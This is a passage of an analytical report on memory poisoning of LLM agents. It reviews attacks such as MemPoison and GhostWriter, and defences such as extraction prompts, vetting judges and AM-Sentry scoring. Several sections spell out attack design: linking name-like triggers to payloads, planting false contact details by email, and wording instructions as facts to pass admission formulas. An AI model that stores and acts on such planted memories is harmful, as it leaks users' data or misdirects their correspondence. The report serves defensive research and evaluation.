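Selection also reduced the attack's effect on answers to ordinary questions. With MINJA's entries in plain storage, the personal agent answered 46 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 93 per cent without an attack, because it kept retrieving poisoned entries for unrelated questions. With Mem0, it answered 92 per cent correctly. The financial agent recovered only partly, from 44 to 69 per cent.

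These results are good news for existing systems, but AgentPoison was an easy attack to stop. It was designed for an attacker who could write directly to the database, not for one who had to get past an extraction model, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to work through conversation.

### An attack built for selective memory

Wang and colleagues designed the MemPoison attack for systems that select what to store. It differs from AgentPoison in how the attacker prepares the text. The attacker joins the trigger and payload into one statement in which each depends on the other, and chooses a trigger that resembles a name. The attacker also shapes the trigger so that questions containing it land close to the poisoned entry in the search, and ordinary questions far from it. A single message is enough to plant the entry.

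The table also includes a control, in which the same payload arrived as an ordinary remark with no trigger.

| Storage | MemPoison: write success | MemPoison: end-to-end | Payload alone: write success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.94, 0.92 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| A-Mem | 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.87, 1.00, 0.99 |
| LangMem | 0.91, 1.00, 0.99 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.79 | 0.93, 1.00, 1.00 |
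| Mem0 | 0.98, 0.94, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.99, 1.00 |

MemPoison worked nearly as well on Mem0 as on plain storage, although Mem0 had almost completely stopped AgentPoison. It also left few signs, since the three agents on Mem0 answered ordinary questions about as accurately after the attack (96, 96 and 89 per cent correct) as before it (93, 94 and 91 per cent).

The attack works because it relies on things a good extraction model should preserve. If a user says that she takes a certain medicine only when she travels, the model should keep those two facts linked. Preserving names matters even more, because a memory that replaced "Leeds" with "a northern city" would be useless. Wang and colleagues found that the extraction model left name-like triggers alone but often treated other triggers as loosely connected words and smoothed them into normal English, for example by adding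 a conjunction.

They also removed each ingredient of the attack in turn, using Mem0. Without the link between trigger and payload, write success fell to between 0.49 and 0.58 and end-to-end success fell to zero. Without the resemblance to a name, write success stayed between 0.82 and 0.92, but end-to-end success fell to 0.68, 0.36 and 0.62 across the three agents. The link therefore contributed more to the attack's success than the resemblance did. Better extraction would not obviously weaken either ingredient, and a more capable model should be better at detecting that two parts of a sentence belong together.

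The control is more worrying than MemPoison itself, because the three selective systems stored the bare payload in 87 to 100 per cent of attempts. This suggests that with AgentPoison they had probably been removing the trigger but often keeping the harmful content, which the strict definition of a successful write hides. The bare payload had no effect on the answers in this study and was never the first memory retrieved for a test question, but the study was testing for a backdoor. These systems select for relevance, and a false statement can be as relevant as a true one. A false statement about a user's diet, for instance, needs no trigger to be retrieved when she asks what to cook.

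Later memory maintenance did not remove the entry either. After planting it, Wang and colleagues ran up to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the memory system merged, updated or forgot entries. The attack's end-to-end success rate was still 0.92 after merging, 0.95 after updating and 0.90 after forgetting. Merging did more damage to legitimate memories. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 0.93 after 10 rounds to 0.81 after 40, which the researchers attribute to details that the model blended or invented as it summarized.

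Two conditions limit the danger. The end-to-end figures apply to questions containing the trigger, so the attacker has to get that phrase into a later conversation, perhaps through a document the user asks about. The attacker also has to be able to speak to the agent or put text in front of it. In the experiments, the attacker took part in the conversation, which is realistic for a team assistant that uses one memory store for everyone in a chat channel. For a private assistant, the text would have to arrive through a web page or an email, a route that Wang and colleagues describe but do not measure.

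### Adding a cheap filter

A developer might hope to keep the extraction model as the main defence and support it with something simple. Wang and colleagues tested two such additions. The first, a perplexity filter, uses a language model to measure how unlikely a text is and rejects candidate memories that score above a threshold, on the assumption that engineered triggers read like gibberish. They computed the scores with GPT-2, a small, old model. In the other test, a second model paraphrased each candidate before the software saved it and each question before the search, to break any match that depended on exact wording.

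| Added filter | MemPoison: end-to-end | Accuracy on ordinary questions, with MemPoison stored | AgentPoison: end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of at most 200 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Perplexity of at most 150 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Perplexity of at most 100 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity of at most 75 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Paraphrasing by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
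| Paraphrasing by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Paraphrasing by Qwen3.5-plus | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

In the main experiments, without an added filter, accuracy on ordinary questions after MemPoison ranged from 0.84 to 0.96. A perplexity filter at its strictest threshold lowered accuracy to 0.71, and the attack still succeeded on 40 per cent of triggered questions. Legitimate memories contain many surprising words, such as surnames and product codes, so a filter strict enough to weaken the attack also discards many of them. A looser threshold reduces accuracy less but hardly affects the attack.

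Paraphrasing fails because it repeats what extraction has already done to the text. A good paraphraser keeps names unchanged, and it is no more likely than the extraction model to break up a coherent sentence. Paraphrasing stopped AgentPoison completely, but Mem0 had stopped it almost completely without paraphrasing.

The tests may not measure what the filters add to extraction. With the loosest perplexity threshold, AgentPoison succeeded on 39 per cent of triggered questions, a higher rate than on any of the three selective systems without a filter. This suggests that the researchers tested the filter on plain storage. If so, the results show how a filter performs in place of extraction, and combining the two might work somewhat better.

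### When the answering model also decides what to store

The best result for the extraction model comes from a different kind of agent, Nous Research's self-improving Hermes. In Hermes, the model that talks to the user also decides what to store, much as in ChatGPT's first memory feature. Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes through its normal chat interface by presenting a malicious medical recommendation, with a trigger, as the user's personal preference. They then opened a new session and asked medical questions containing the trigger.

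They repeated this with seven models. Wang and colleagues had also used four of these in an earlier test, in which they changed the model behind the agent and, by their account, let the memory system write the memories.

| Model | Earlier test: write success | Earlier test: end-to-end | Hermes: write success | Hermes: end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
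| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused to store the entry in four out of five attempts, without a vetting judge or any other added defence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stored it in 83 per cent of attempts, and three models stored it every time and always acted on it.

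Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment, the training that makes a model avoid harmful behaviour. They think Claude recognized the input as malicious when it had to decide whether to store it. In the earlier test, Claude only answered questions using an entry already in memory, and it followed the payload more often than most of the other models. The researchers conclude that alignment may help more when a model decides what to store than when it answers from stored memories. This is plausible because the model receives the suspicious message itself when it decides what to store. By the time it answers, the content has become a short note in the assistant's own memory, with little to mark it as suspicious.

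However, the comparison changes several things at once. Hermes has its own memory system, while the earlier GPT-4o-mini test presumably used the personal agent on Mem0, since the figures for the two are identical. The content also differed, because the Hermes payload was harmful medical advice, which safety training specifically teaches models to guard against. Claude might have accepted a false claim about which hotel the user prefers.

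In the earlier test, write success varied from 0.92 to 0.98 across answering models, though changing the answering model should have had no effect if the memory system did all the writing. The variation could be chance. If the answering model did take part in extraction, then Claude, which is supposed to be strong at extraction, let the attack through in 92 per cent of attempts. It is hard to know which explanation is right without a run that changes only the extraction model and keeps the memory system and payload fixed.

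The published rates also give some evidence that Claude was more cautious at both stages in Hermes. If failed writes count as failures in the end-to-end figures, Claude acted on the entry in about 60 per cent of cases once it was in memory (0.12 divided by 0.20), compared with 96 per cent in the earlier test. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86 and 90 per cent. If the stage alone explained Claude's caution, its answers should have been about as easy to influence in Hermes as before. They were harder to influence, which suggests that the medical content is part of the explanation, though the 60 per cent may be unreliable because so few writes succeeded.

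The Hermes results also don't include how often each model stored honest preferences. A model that rarely saves anything would have a low write success rate too, but the assistant would often forget what its users told it.

A success rate of 0.20 would be a large improvement on 0.98, but it might not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, five of them would give a 67 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeating the same message to the same model would probably succeed less often than that, but an attacker can reword it. The case for relying on the extraction model would be much stronger if Claude's result held for everyday falsehoods as well as dangerous advice.

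### What a stricter prompt can do

Most developers cannot retrain the model they use, but they can change its extraction prompt. A stricter prompt can limit what form an entry takes, what it is about, or whose statements it can be based on.

*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026), a further study of how to train memory managers, includes a complete extraction prompt with strict rules about form. Each fact must describe exactly one event, preference, intention or personal attribute in at most 20 words, name its subject and make sense on its own. The model must also ignore system-level instructions and other control text, and record which turn of the conversation each fact came from.

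Some of these rules would hinder an attacker. Ignoring control text is a sensible defence against the Bedrock attack, in which a web page imitated the developer's tags, provided that the model recognizes the imitation. The limit of one fact per entry might separate a trigger from its payload. But the prompt lets the model merge statements about the same event, and an attacker can try to turn the two parts into one fact by making them depend on each other. The requirement for explicit names favours triggers that look like names. Preferences come first on the list of things to remember, and Wang and colleagues disguised their payload in Hermes as a preference. Yan and colleagues wrote the prompt to get accurate answers from honest conversations and did not test it against attacks.

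Restricting what an assistant can remember to certain subjects can work well if its job is narrow. Mem0's *Custom instructions* page explains how a developer can specify which facts to record, such as order numbers and customer details, and warns that broad prompts let in unrelated facts. A shop's assistant that saves only order details should not save medical advice. It could still save a false order number, because the rule restricts only the topic. This approach is hard to use for a general assistant, since its users expect it to remember whatever matters to them.

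The most promising restriction is to extract only from the user's own messages. This would block a route that worked in several product exploits, in which text from a web page or document entered the assistant's reply and spread from there. Under this rule, the extraction model should take nothing from the reply, even if the assistant had repeated the hostile claim in its own words.

Mem0 has had a prompt like this. MemoryPlugin's *Smart Extraction*, a guide by the maker of another memory product, reports that Mem0's user-only version warns the model in capital letters that it will be penalized for including information from assistant or system messages. According to the guide, models attribute statements to the wrong speaker often enough to justify the threat. That is also a weakness of the approach, because the model may fail to follow a rule in its prompt. Software could enforce the rule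 by removing the assistant's messages before they reach the model, but then the model would lack the context to interpret a user's reply such as "yes, the second one".

Even if perfectly enforced, a rule restricting extraction to user messages would not filter out text that arrives as the user's message. The companies that put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites sent their requests this way, and so does anyone who persuades a user to paste in a document. According to MemoryPlugin, the recommended practice is to extract what a pasted document contains instead of noting that the user shared it. When a team shares an assistant, the attacker may be one of the users. Wang and colleagues planted MemPoison by talking to the agent, so the rule would not have stopped them.

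### What Mem0's prompt asks for now

Mem0 no longer follows the user-only rule by default. The Commonplace project's review of Mem0's code, last checked on May 30, 2026, found that the active prompt extracts from both user and assistant messages.

The change brought a large benefit for honest users. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports results on LongMemEval, a set of tests of long-term memory. On questions about what the assistant had said in a single session, Mem0's score rose from 46.4 to 98.2. On questions about what the user had said, it rose only from 94.3 to 98.6. The new search may account for some of the gain, but the contrast suggests that much of it came from storing the assistant's statements. A developer who returned to the stricter rule would probably lose a good part of that gain. The assistant might forget, for example, which restaurant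 it had recommended.

Other instructions in the current prompt also favour keeping more. As MemoryPlugin describes it, the model should extract when it is uncertain, because software can remove a duplicate later but cannot recover a fact that was never saved. It should usually produce five to fifteen memories from a conversation of ten or more messages, and if it has fewer than three, it should reread the conversation. It must not drop a name, title, date or number to shorten an entry, and it should prefer a fuller entry that records a change and the reason for it to several bare facts.

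Each of these instructions is reasonable for a personal assistant. But AgentPoison failed because extraction models dropped its trigger, stored it separately from the payload or reworded it, and the new instructions discourage all three when the trigger looks like a name or part of a meaningful statement. Wang and colleagues tested the older Mem0, so their results don't show how well the current version resists attack. An attack like AgentPoison, whose trigger is plainly noise, may still fail, but one like MemPoison seems likely to get into the store more easily than before.

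Retrieval has also changed, which could make attacks harder or easier. According to Mem0's migration guide, search now combines similarity of meaning with keyword matching and gives a higher score to entries that mention the same names as the question. Wang and colleagues expect their triggers to transfer less well to systems that combine embeddings with keywords. But a trigger disguised as a name could raise the poisoned entry's score, because the entry and the later question would both contain it.

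Mem0 now keeps some record of who said what. According to its release notes, the software returns a field called "attributed_to" with stored entries. The Commonplace review describes attribution as part of the extraction model's output, so if the model mistakes the assistant's words for the user's, the label will be wrong too. The review also found that the open-source version does not keep enough information to trace an entry back to the exact passage it came from. A developer who later finds a suspicious memory may know which speaker the model attributed it to, but not which web page that speaker was repeating.

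## The case for a separate vetting judge

Mem0's current extraction prompt instructs the model to save a fact when in doubt. A developer worried about poisoning would prefer the opposite default, but one prompt can hardly contain both. With a vetting judge, the developer can keep the generous extraction prompt and check the candidate memories in a second call. The extraction model still selects useful facts, and the judge only decides whether each one is safe to save.

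A judge can also reject an entry with little effect on the conversation. When the chat model does its own extraction, as in ChatGPT's first memory feature, it has to help the user and protect the memory store in the same response. A judge examines the candidate entry after extraction, often when the user already has the answer. If it wrongly rejects the entry, the assistant will lack a fact later, but the current reply stays the same.

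The judge also needs no tools. It reads text and returns a verdict, which ordinary software carries out. Hostile text that takes control of an agent may get it to send an email, but the same text can at most make the judge return a wrong verdict. A poisoned entry that the judge wrongly accepts would have entered the store anyway without the judge. The developer can also run the judge on a different model, which may catch different problems, and replace it later without changing the rest of the memory system.

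The argument depends on the judge applying a different criterion from the extraction model. *Forget to Improve* (2026), a study of agents that keep a small memory on the user's device, tested a scorer that admitted entries purely for their expected usefulness. Poisoned entries scored well, and the attack got in about 80 per cent of the time, as often as when the agent kept everything. The attack failed once the researchers added a penalty for doubtful origin. A second model that also selects for usefulness may therefore add very little protection.

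### GhostWriter: poisoned memories by email

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested judges under attack in detail in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They first built an attack, GhostWriter, on an office assistant that reads its user's email and calendar. The attacker can only send the user messages. He may be a stranger who knows only what is on the company's website, or a colleague or supplier who knows the names of people and projects. He wants to make the agent give wrong information, reveal private data, secretly copy an outsider into correspondence, or do things the user has not authorized.

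When the message arrives, the agent processes it automatically and its memory system stores the content. Later, the user makes an ordinary request, such as asking the agent to email a client, and the agent retrieves the entry and acts on it. To make retrieval more likely, the attacker can sort a public collection of emails by topic and reword the message until its embedding is close to the embeddings of emails on the expected topic. In the experiments, this worked even though the attacker and the agents used different embedding models.

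Torres and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios, each with a directive version that gave orders and a descriptive version that stated false facts, such as that an outsider had joined the team, or made polite requests. They ran the scenarios five times each against every combination of five memory systems (Mem0, A-Mem, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL) and four models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Before each attack they reset the agent's memory to what it had built up from a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar entries.

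The write success rate averaged about 98 per cent. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite content before storing it, ever failed to preserve the attacker's content. Extraction had nearly defeated AgentPoison in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but it gave almost no protection against ordinary business emails. The activation rate, or how often the agent acted on the entry, averaged about 60 per cent. Torres and colleagues describe this as the rate after retrieval, so the end-to-end rate may be somewhat lower. The lowest activation rate was 28 per cent, for ExpeL running on Llama. ExpeL stores records of past tasks, which its agent treats as examples rather than established facts.

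### Three admission policies

Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry. It intercepts each candidate memory before the memory system saves it, so it works with all five systems. It also screens entries again when the agent retrieves them. Torres and colleagues wrote three admission policies of increasing strictness.

Under the first policy, a judge gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the information is likely to be useful in future. This adds a second opinion on the same question.

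The second policy takes the final decision away from the model. The judge fills in four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary software combines them by a fixed formula.

| Score | Guidance to the judge |
|---|---|
| Origin (o) | User 1.0; internal message 0.8; client 0.5; untrusted sender 0.2; unknown 0.0 |
| Trust (r) | Reliability of the information: high 1.0; medium 0.5; low 0.0 |
| Type (t) | Instruction 1.0; workflow 0.7; preference 0.5; contact information 0.1; fact 0.0 |
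| Utility (u) | Essential 1.0; moderately useful 0.5; not useful 0.0 |

From these the software computes two numbers:

Usefulness: U = 0.6u + 0.4r

Vulnerability: V = t × (1 − o)

It saves the candidate only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. A developer who finds a bad entry can check which score let it through, which wouldn't be possible with only a yes or no.

The third policy replaces the four scores with a seven-item checklist and adds a second judge to check on the first.

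### The four-score rule in numbers

Suppose an untrusted sender emails an instruction to copy him into all client correspondence. Its type score is 1.0 and its origin score is 0.2, so V = 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. That is above the limit, so the software rejects the instruction however useful the judge rates it.

Now suppose the same sender writes that a colleague's email address has changed and gives an address that he controls. This is contact information, so V = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, far below the limit. The entry must also be useful enough. If the judge rates the address as essential but gives the sender the lowest trust score, U = 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the software saves the entry. If the judge rates the address as only moderately useful, the lowest trust score reduces U to 0.3 and the software rejects the entry, but a medium trust score raises U to 0.5 and the software saves it.

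The next user who asks the agent to email that colleague will send the message to the attacker. Torres and colleagues use this attack to illustrate GhostWriter's two phases, but their formula gives it one of the lowest possible vulnerability scores.

The complete set of vulnerability scores, using the values in the guidance, makes the pattern plain:

| Type of statement | User | Internal | Client | Untrusted | Unknown |
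|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80, rejected | 1.00, rejected |
| Workflow | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70, rejected |
| Preference | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Contact information | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fact | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only three of the 25 combinations of type and origin reach the limit. The formula multiplies the two scores, so a low type score keeps the result below the limit however suspect the sender is. Preferences, contact details and facts therefore never fail the vulnerability test, even when they have no known source. A workflow from an untrusted sender, such as a new procedure for sending out proposals, also passes, with a score of 0.56.

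The harm a memory does depends on how the agent later uses it, but the rule treats instructions as dangerous and facts as harmless. If an entry contains only a name and an address, and the agent later looks up that address and sends a confidential contract there, the entry has had the same effect as an instruction. An attacker can also phrase an instruction as a fact. Instead of asking the agent to copy someone into every message, he can mention that this person now handles records and is glad to be kept informed. The second wording may get a lower type score for the same result, which gives attackers a reason to use it.

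A developer could raise the score for contact information from 0.1 to 0.8. The false change of address would then have V = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the software would reject it. The same change from a client would score 0.4 and pass. However, the software would also reject the real new address of anyone the agent didn't already know, and facts about bank accounts, deadlines and meeting places would need similar adjustments. A developer who kept making them would be scoring the possible consequences of each statement, which is roughly what the checklist does.

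### The checklist and the second judge

Under the third policy, the first judge scores seven items from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a safer or more valuable memory. The last column shows scores chosen for this report to illustrate the false change of address.

| Item | What earns 1.0 | What earns 0.0 | False change of address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | No potential for harm | Could change the agent's behaviour | 0.0 |
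| Sensitivity | No sensitive data | Overrides sensitive data | 0.0 or 1.0 |
| Source trust | The user | An untrusted outsider | 0.0 |
| Contradiction | No conflict with other memories | Contradicts several memories | 0.5 |
| Instruction | Information | A directive | 1.0 |
| Verifiability | Verifiable | Unverifiable | 0.0 |
| Justification | Clear future use | No apparent use | 1.0 |

The software immediately rejects any candidate with a vulnerability score below 0.6. Torres and colleagues define this score by the content's possible consequences, including redirected communications, unauthorized actions and leaked information. A false change of address could redirect communications, so a competent judge should reject it at this step even though it contains no command.

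The policy relies heavily on the first item, so if the judge missed the danger there, the remaining items might not catch it. The software averages sensitivity and source trust into a critical score C and the last four items into a second score N, and it rejects the candidate if F = 0.6C + 0.4N is below 0.4. With the scores in the table, N is 0.625. If the judge treats an email address as sensitive data, C = 0 and F = 0.25, so the software rejects the entry. If it doesn't, C = 0.5 and F = 0.55, so the software accepts it.

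When a candidate passes, the second judge receives its seven scores and the metadata about its source, and looks for signs that an injected prompt compromised the first judge. If the metadata records an external sender and the first judge gave source trust a score of 1.0, something has probably gone wrong. According to the paper's protocol, the second judge does not receive the candidate memory itself, so the attacker's wording can't reach it directly.

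This is a sensible precaution, but it covers only a narrow kind of failure. If an attacker merely persuades the first judge with a believable email, the judge's scores will still be consistent with one another. Torres and colleagues did not test the checklist without the second judge, so its contribution is unknown.

### What the judges stopped

Torres and colleagues report results for the descriptive emails, which were harder to detect. For comparison, they tested A-MAC, an admission system that Zhang and colleagues designed to select useful memories.

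| Admission policy | Attacks written to memory with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini | Attacks written to memory with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 98% on average across all four models | Included in the average |
| A-MAC | 84% on average across all four models; never below 54% | Included in the average |
| Yes or no | About 97%, about 80% and nearly all, respectively | Fewer, but the judge also rejected honest entries |
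| Four scores | 71% at best with GPT-5.4-mini; 70 to 84% with Gemini; little change with DeepSeek | More than with yes or no |
| Checklist and second judge | 15% on average | 77% |

The yes-or-no judge was almost entirely ineffective, as expected of a judge that considers only usefulness. DeepSeek rejected some of the emails, but only because it judged them to be of little value.

Even with the four scores, at least 70 per cent of the attacks still got through, probably because a polite email about a new colleague or procedure can stay under the formula's vulnerability limit. Torres and colleagues don't publish the individual scores, so this is hard to confirm. With DeepSeek the four scores sometimes did worse than the simple question, probably because the formula lets a good trust score make up for low utility.

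Only the checklist made a large difference. It reduced the write success rate from about 98 to 15 per cent on three of the four models but failed on Llama, a much smaller model. Torres and colleagues attribute this failure to the strict and precise format. Adding the screen at retrieval reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to below 12 per cent on the other three models and to 20 per cent on Llama.

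The results are grouped by the model behind the agent, and the judge appears to have run on the same model. If so, the experiment tested asking that model a second question, but not using a different model as the judge. A developer whose agent runs on Llama could choose a better model as the judge, which might eliminate the failure.

To measure how the policies affected usefulness, the researchers gave each agent questions and tasks about the simulated week. Some depended on information that had changed during the week, such as a postponed deadline. They compared the agent's answers with reference answers, had a model grade them, and checked whether the agent called the right tool. On A-Mem, the similarity score stayed near its original value with DeepSeek and fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with the other models under the stricter settings. The model's grades were sometimes higher with the four-score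 policy than with no policy, and GPT-5.4-mini chose tools more accurately as the policies became stricter. Llama lost accuracy with each policy because it rejected honest entries indiscriminately. ExpeL also tended to do worse under stricter policies.

These losses are small, but the test was easy. All five examples that Torres and colleagues publish from the simulated week come from inside the user's company, while the attack email they print comes from an outside vendor. If the rest of the material is similar, a judge could do well by distrusting outsiders and lose little on the utility test. A real user also gets honest emails from senders the agent has no record of, and wants the agent to remember some of those emails.

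Torres and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence. An attacker who had read the four-score formula would write every message as a fact.

### One small judge for ten models

A second study did separate the judge from the model it protected. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark also called *MemPoison* but unrelated to the attack by Wang and colleagues. It contains 1,227 hand-checked cases in which poisoned text reaches memory through the user, a tool or another agent. They ran the cases on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash, and used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the judge for all of them. The judge read each candidate memory with some information about its context and returned a risk score, a verdict and a short reason.

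They distinguish three kinds of attack. In the simplest, a single entry is harmful by itself. In the second, the attacker spreads the content over several plausible-looking entries that do damage only when the agent retrieves them together. In the third, the entry has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a monthly report. The figures are end-to-end success rates, averaged over the ten models. For comparison, the last column shows the results of a simple rule that rejects candidates that seem to overwrite trusted memories.

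| Attack | No defence | Vetting judge | Consistency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful entry | 45.4% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| Content spread over several entries | 51.7% | 22.4% | 22.5% |
| Dormant entry | 76.7% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| All cases | 62.6% | 17.8% | 20.1% |

This is probably the best evidence for a separate judge. An 8-billion-parameter model cut successful attacks by more than two thirds on agents that mostly ran on larger, more capable models. Accuracy on tasks without an attack fell only from 94.4 to 93.8 per cent.

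The judge was weakest against attacks that spread content over several entries. It stopped 57 per cent of those that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about three quarters for the other two kinds of attack. It can compare a fragment with what is already in memory, but not with later fragments or the user's future requests. A judge that examines one candidate at a time would have the same difficulty on any model.

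The rule without a language model did nearly as well as the judge overall and better on the simplest attacks. When Gao and colleagues combined the rule with a filter for unusual content and a preference for reliable sources at retrieval, the overall rate fell to 10.7 per cent, lower than with the judge. So a judge may be worth having, but these results don't support relying on it alone.

### Admission controls built for usefulness

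Other researchers filter what enters memory for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Agents that save everything slow down and retrieve irrelevant entries, and they may also save their own mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies memory that consists of past tasks and the agent's solutions to them. It compares four policies for adding to this memory on three agents, which answer questions about medical records, plan a car's path and classify attacks on a network. The fixed policy keeps the initial memory and adds nothing. Under another policy, a model judge decides whether each solution is good enough to save, and under a third, a strict evaluator compares the solution with the correct answer.

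| Policy | Medical records: accuracy (entries) | Driving: success rate (entries) | Network attacks: accuracy (entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Save everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Model judge | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict evaluator | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, saving everything was worse than saving nothing, because agents imitate what they retrieve. An agent that retrieves a wrong solution to a similar task tends to repeat the error, and if it then saves the result, the error can spread. The experiments did not include an attacker, but a planted entry could presumably spread in the same way, which strengthens the case for checking entries before saving them.

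The model judge helped greatly with medical records but hardly at all with network attacks. In the driving task it kept almost as many entries as the strict evaluator but still did worse than the fixed memory, so it must often have kept the wrong ones. The strict evaluator had the correct answers, which no judge has in ordinary use, so the gap between their results gives some idea of how much worse a judge does without them.

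A-MAC applies the same idea to facts from conversations. In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, each candidate receives a weighted sum of five scores:

S = w₁ × utility + w₂ × confidence + w₃ × novelty + w₄ × recency + w₅ × type

A single model call estimates utility, the chance that the information will be useful later. Rules compute the other four scores. Confidence measures how closely the candidate's wording matches something in the conversation. Novelty is high if no stored entry resembles the candidate, and recency halves about every 69 hours. The type score is higher for lasting information, such as preferences and statements of identity, than for passing moods. The researchers learned the weights and the threshold from conversations with labelled examples.

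On held-out LoCoMo data, A-MAC kept 97 per cent of the memories labelled as worth keeping, but only 42 per cent of the memories it kept had that label. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.583, compared with 0.541 for A-Mem. Removing the type factor lowered the score most, to 0.476, while removing any other factor lowered it by less than 0.03.

Zhang and colleagues present the confidence score as a protection against invented facts, and it does protect against those that the extraction model invents, because they have no match in the conversation. But a false claim in a hostile email matches the email word for word. The claim is also new and recent, and the attacker can present it as a lasting preference. All five scores can therefore favour the attacker, which is consistent with A-MAC letting through 84 per cent of GhostWriter's attacks. Zhang and colleagues never tested A-MAC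 against attackers or claimed that it would stop them, so this isn't a fault in A-MAC as a tool for tidy memory.

*ConsistencyGate* (2026) proposes another gate, and its definition of contamination makes the same limitation explicit. The contamination rate is the share of stored entries that are incorrect, and an entry counts as correct if it agrees with the text from which the model extracted it. A gate could therefore reach a contamination rate of zero and still admit every false statement in every email, as long as each was accurately copied.

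A similar gate failed almost completely in a test with real attacks. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) examines a memory store shared by several agents that debate a question. The gate gave higher scores to statements about things the store already mentioned. Everything the poisoned statements named was already in the store, compared with 53 per cent of what the true ones named, so a false statement about a familiar subject scored higher than a true statement about a new one. The gate rejected none of 122 poisoned writes, and only three after three repairs. In another test it rejected one of 51 attacks and had no effect on how often they succeeded.

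### What a judge costs to run

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the overhead of running a judge on ordinary conversations that contained no attacks. The set-up used a recent version of Mem0, and one small Google model, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, extracted memories, answered questions and screened for attacks. The screen reads each message before extraction, rather than each candidate memory afterwards, so it needs one extra call per message, however many memories the message yields.

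The calls added 1.5 per cent to the number of tokens. The screen blocked three of 750 messages, and blocked the same three each of the three times Bhowmik repeated the experiment. Answers were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with the screen, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit, because blocking one message changes what the model extracts from later ones. Two other defences also changed accuracy on one conversation, by 6 and 9 points, even though they never blocked anything. A test of this size could not have detected a true loss of a point or two.

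These figures suggest that cost is a weak objection to a simple judge. However, they come from chats between two people, with no emails or web pages, and honest business emails contain many more requests that a judge could mistake for an attack.

Judging each candidate separately takes more model calls and more time. AM-Sentry's checklist needs two calls for every memory it admits. According to Mem0's prompt, a longer conversation should yield five to fifteen memories, which would mean ten to thirty extra calls. Torres and colleagues give no figures for delay or tokens. In A-MAC, the one model call took 2.58 of the 2.64 seconds needed per candidate, on a model that the researchers ran themselves. Fifteen such calls in a row would take almost 40 seconds. The software can run them at the same time or in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, but a fact she has just mentioned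 may not be available for her next question.

A system can make fewer model calls by running fast rules on every write and sending only doubtful cases to a model, as *Utility Under Attack* (2026) recommends. The rules in that study took tens of microseconds, compared with about 200 milliseconds for detectors based on small neural networks. Adding a language model as a classifier required a network call and doubled the false alarms on NotInject, a set of harmless texts. But a polite false statement doesn't trigger the rules, so it may never reach the model that could have recognized it.

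A vetting judge may do more harm by rejecting useful memories than by adding time and tokens, and a low attack success rate can hide that loss. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a filter rejected all 23 candidate memories, so nothing entered the store, harmful or otherwise. Gao and colleagues included a control that deliberately rejects every update. Attacks succeeded in only 3.7 per cent of cases, a lower rate than with any real defence in their study, but the agent got only 2.2 per cent of the answers right when a task depended on honest new information.

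Their judge was far from this extreme. They set the thresholds of their defences to keep about 85 per cent of honest memories in a calibration set, which still loses roughly one in seven. Clean accuracy dropped only slightly, but this doesn't show how much the loss matters, because those tasks did not depend on a later update getting past the judge. Later updates are much of the purpose of memory in a personal assistant, and a user whose assistant loses one in seven of them may well turn the judge off.

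## The case that a second model repeats the first one's check

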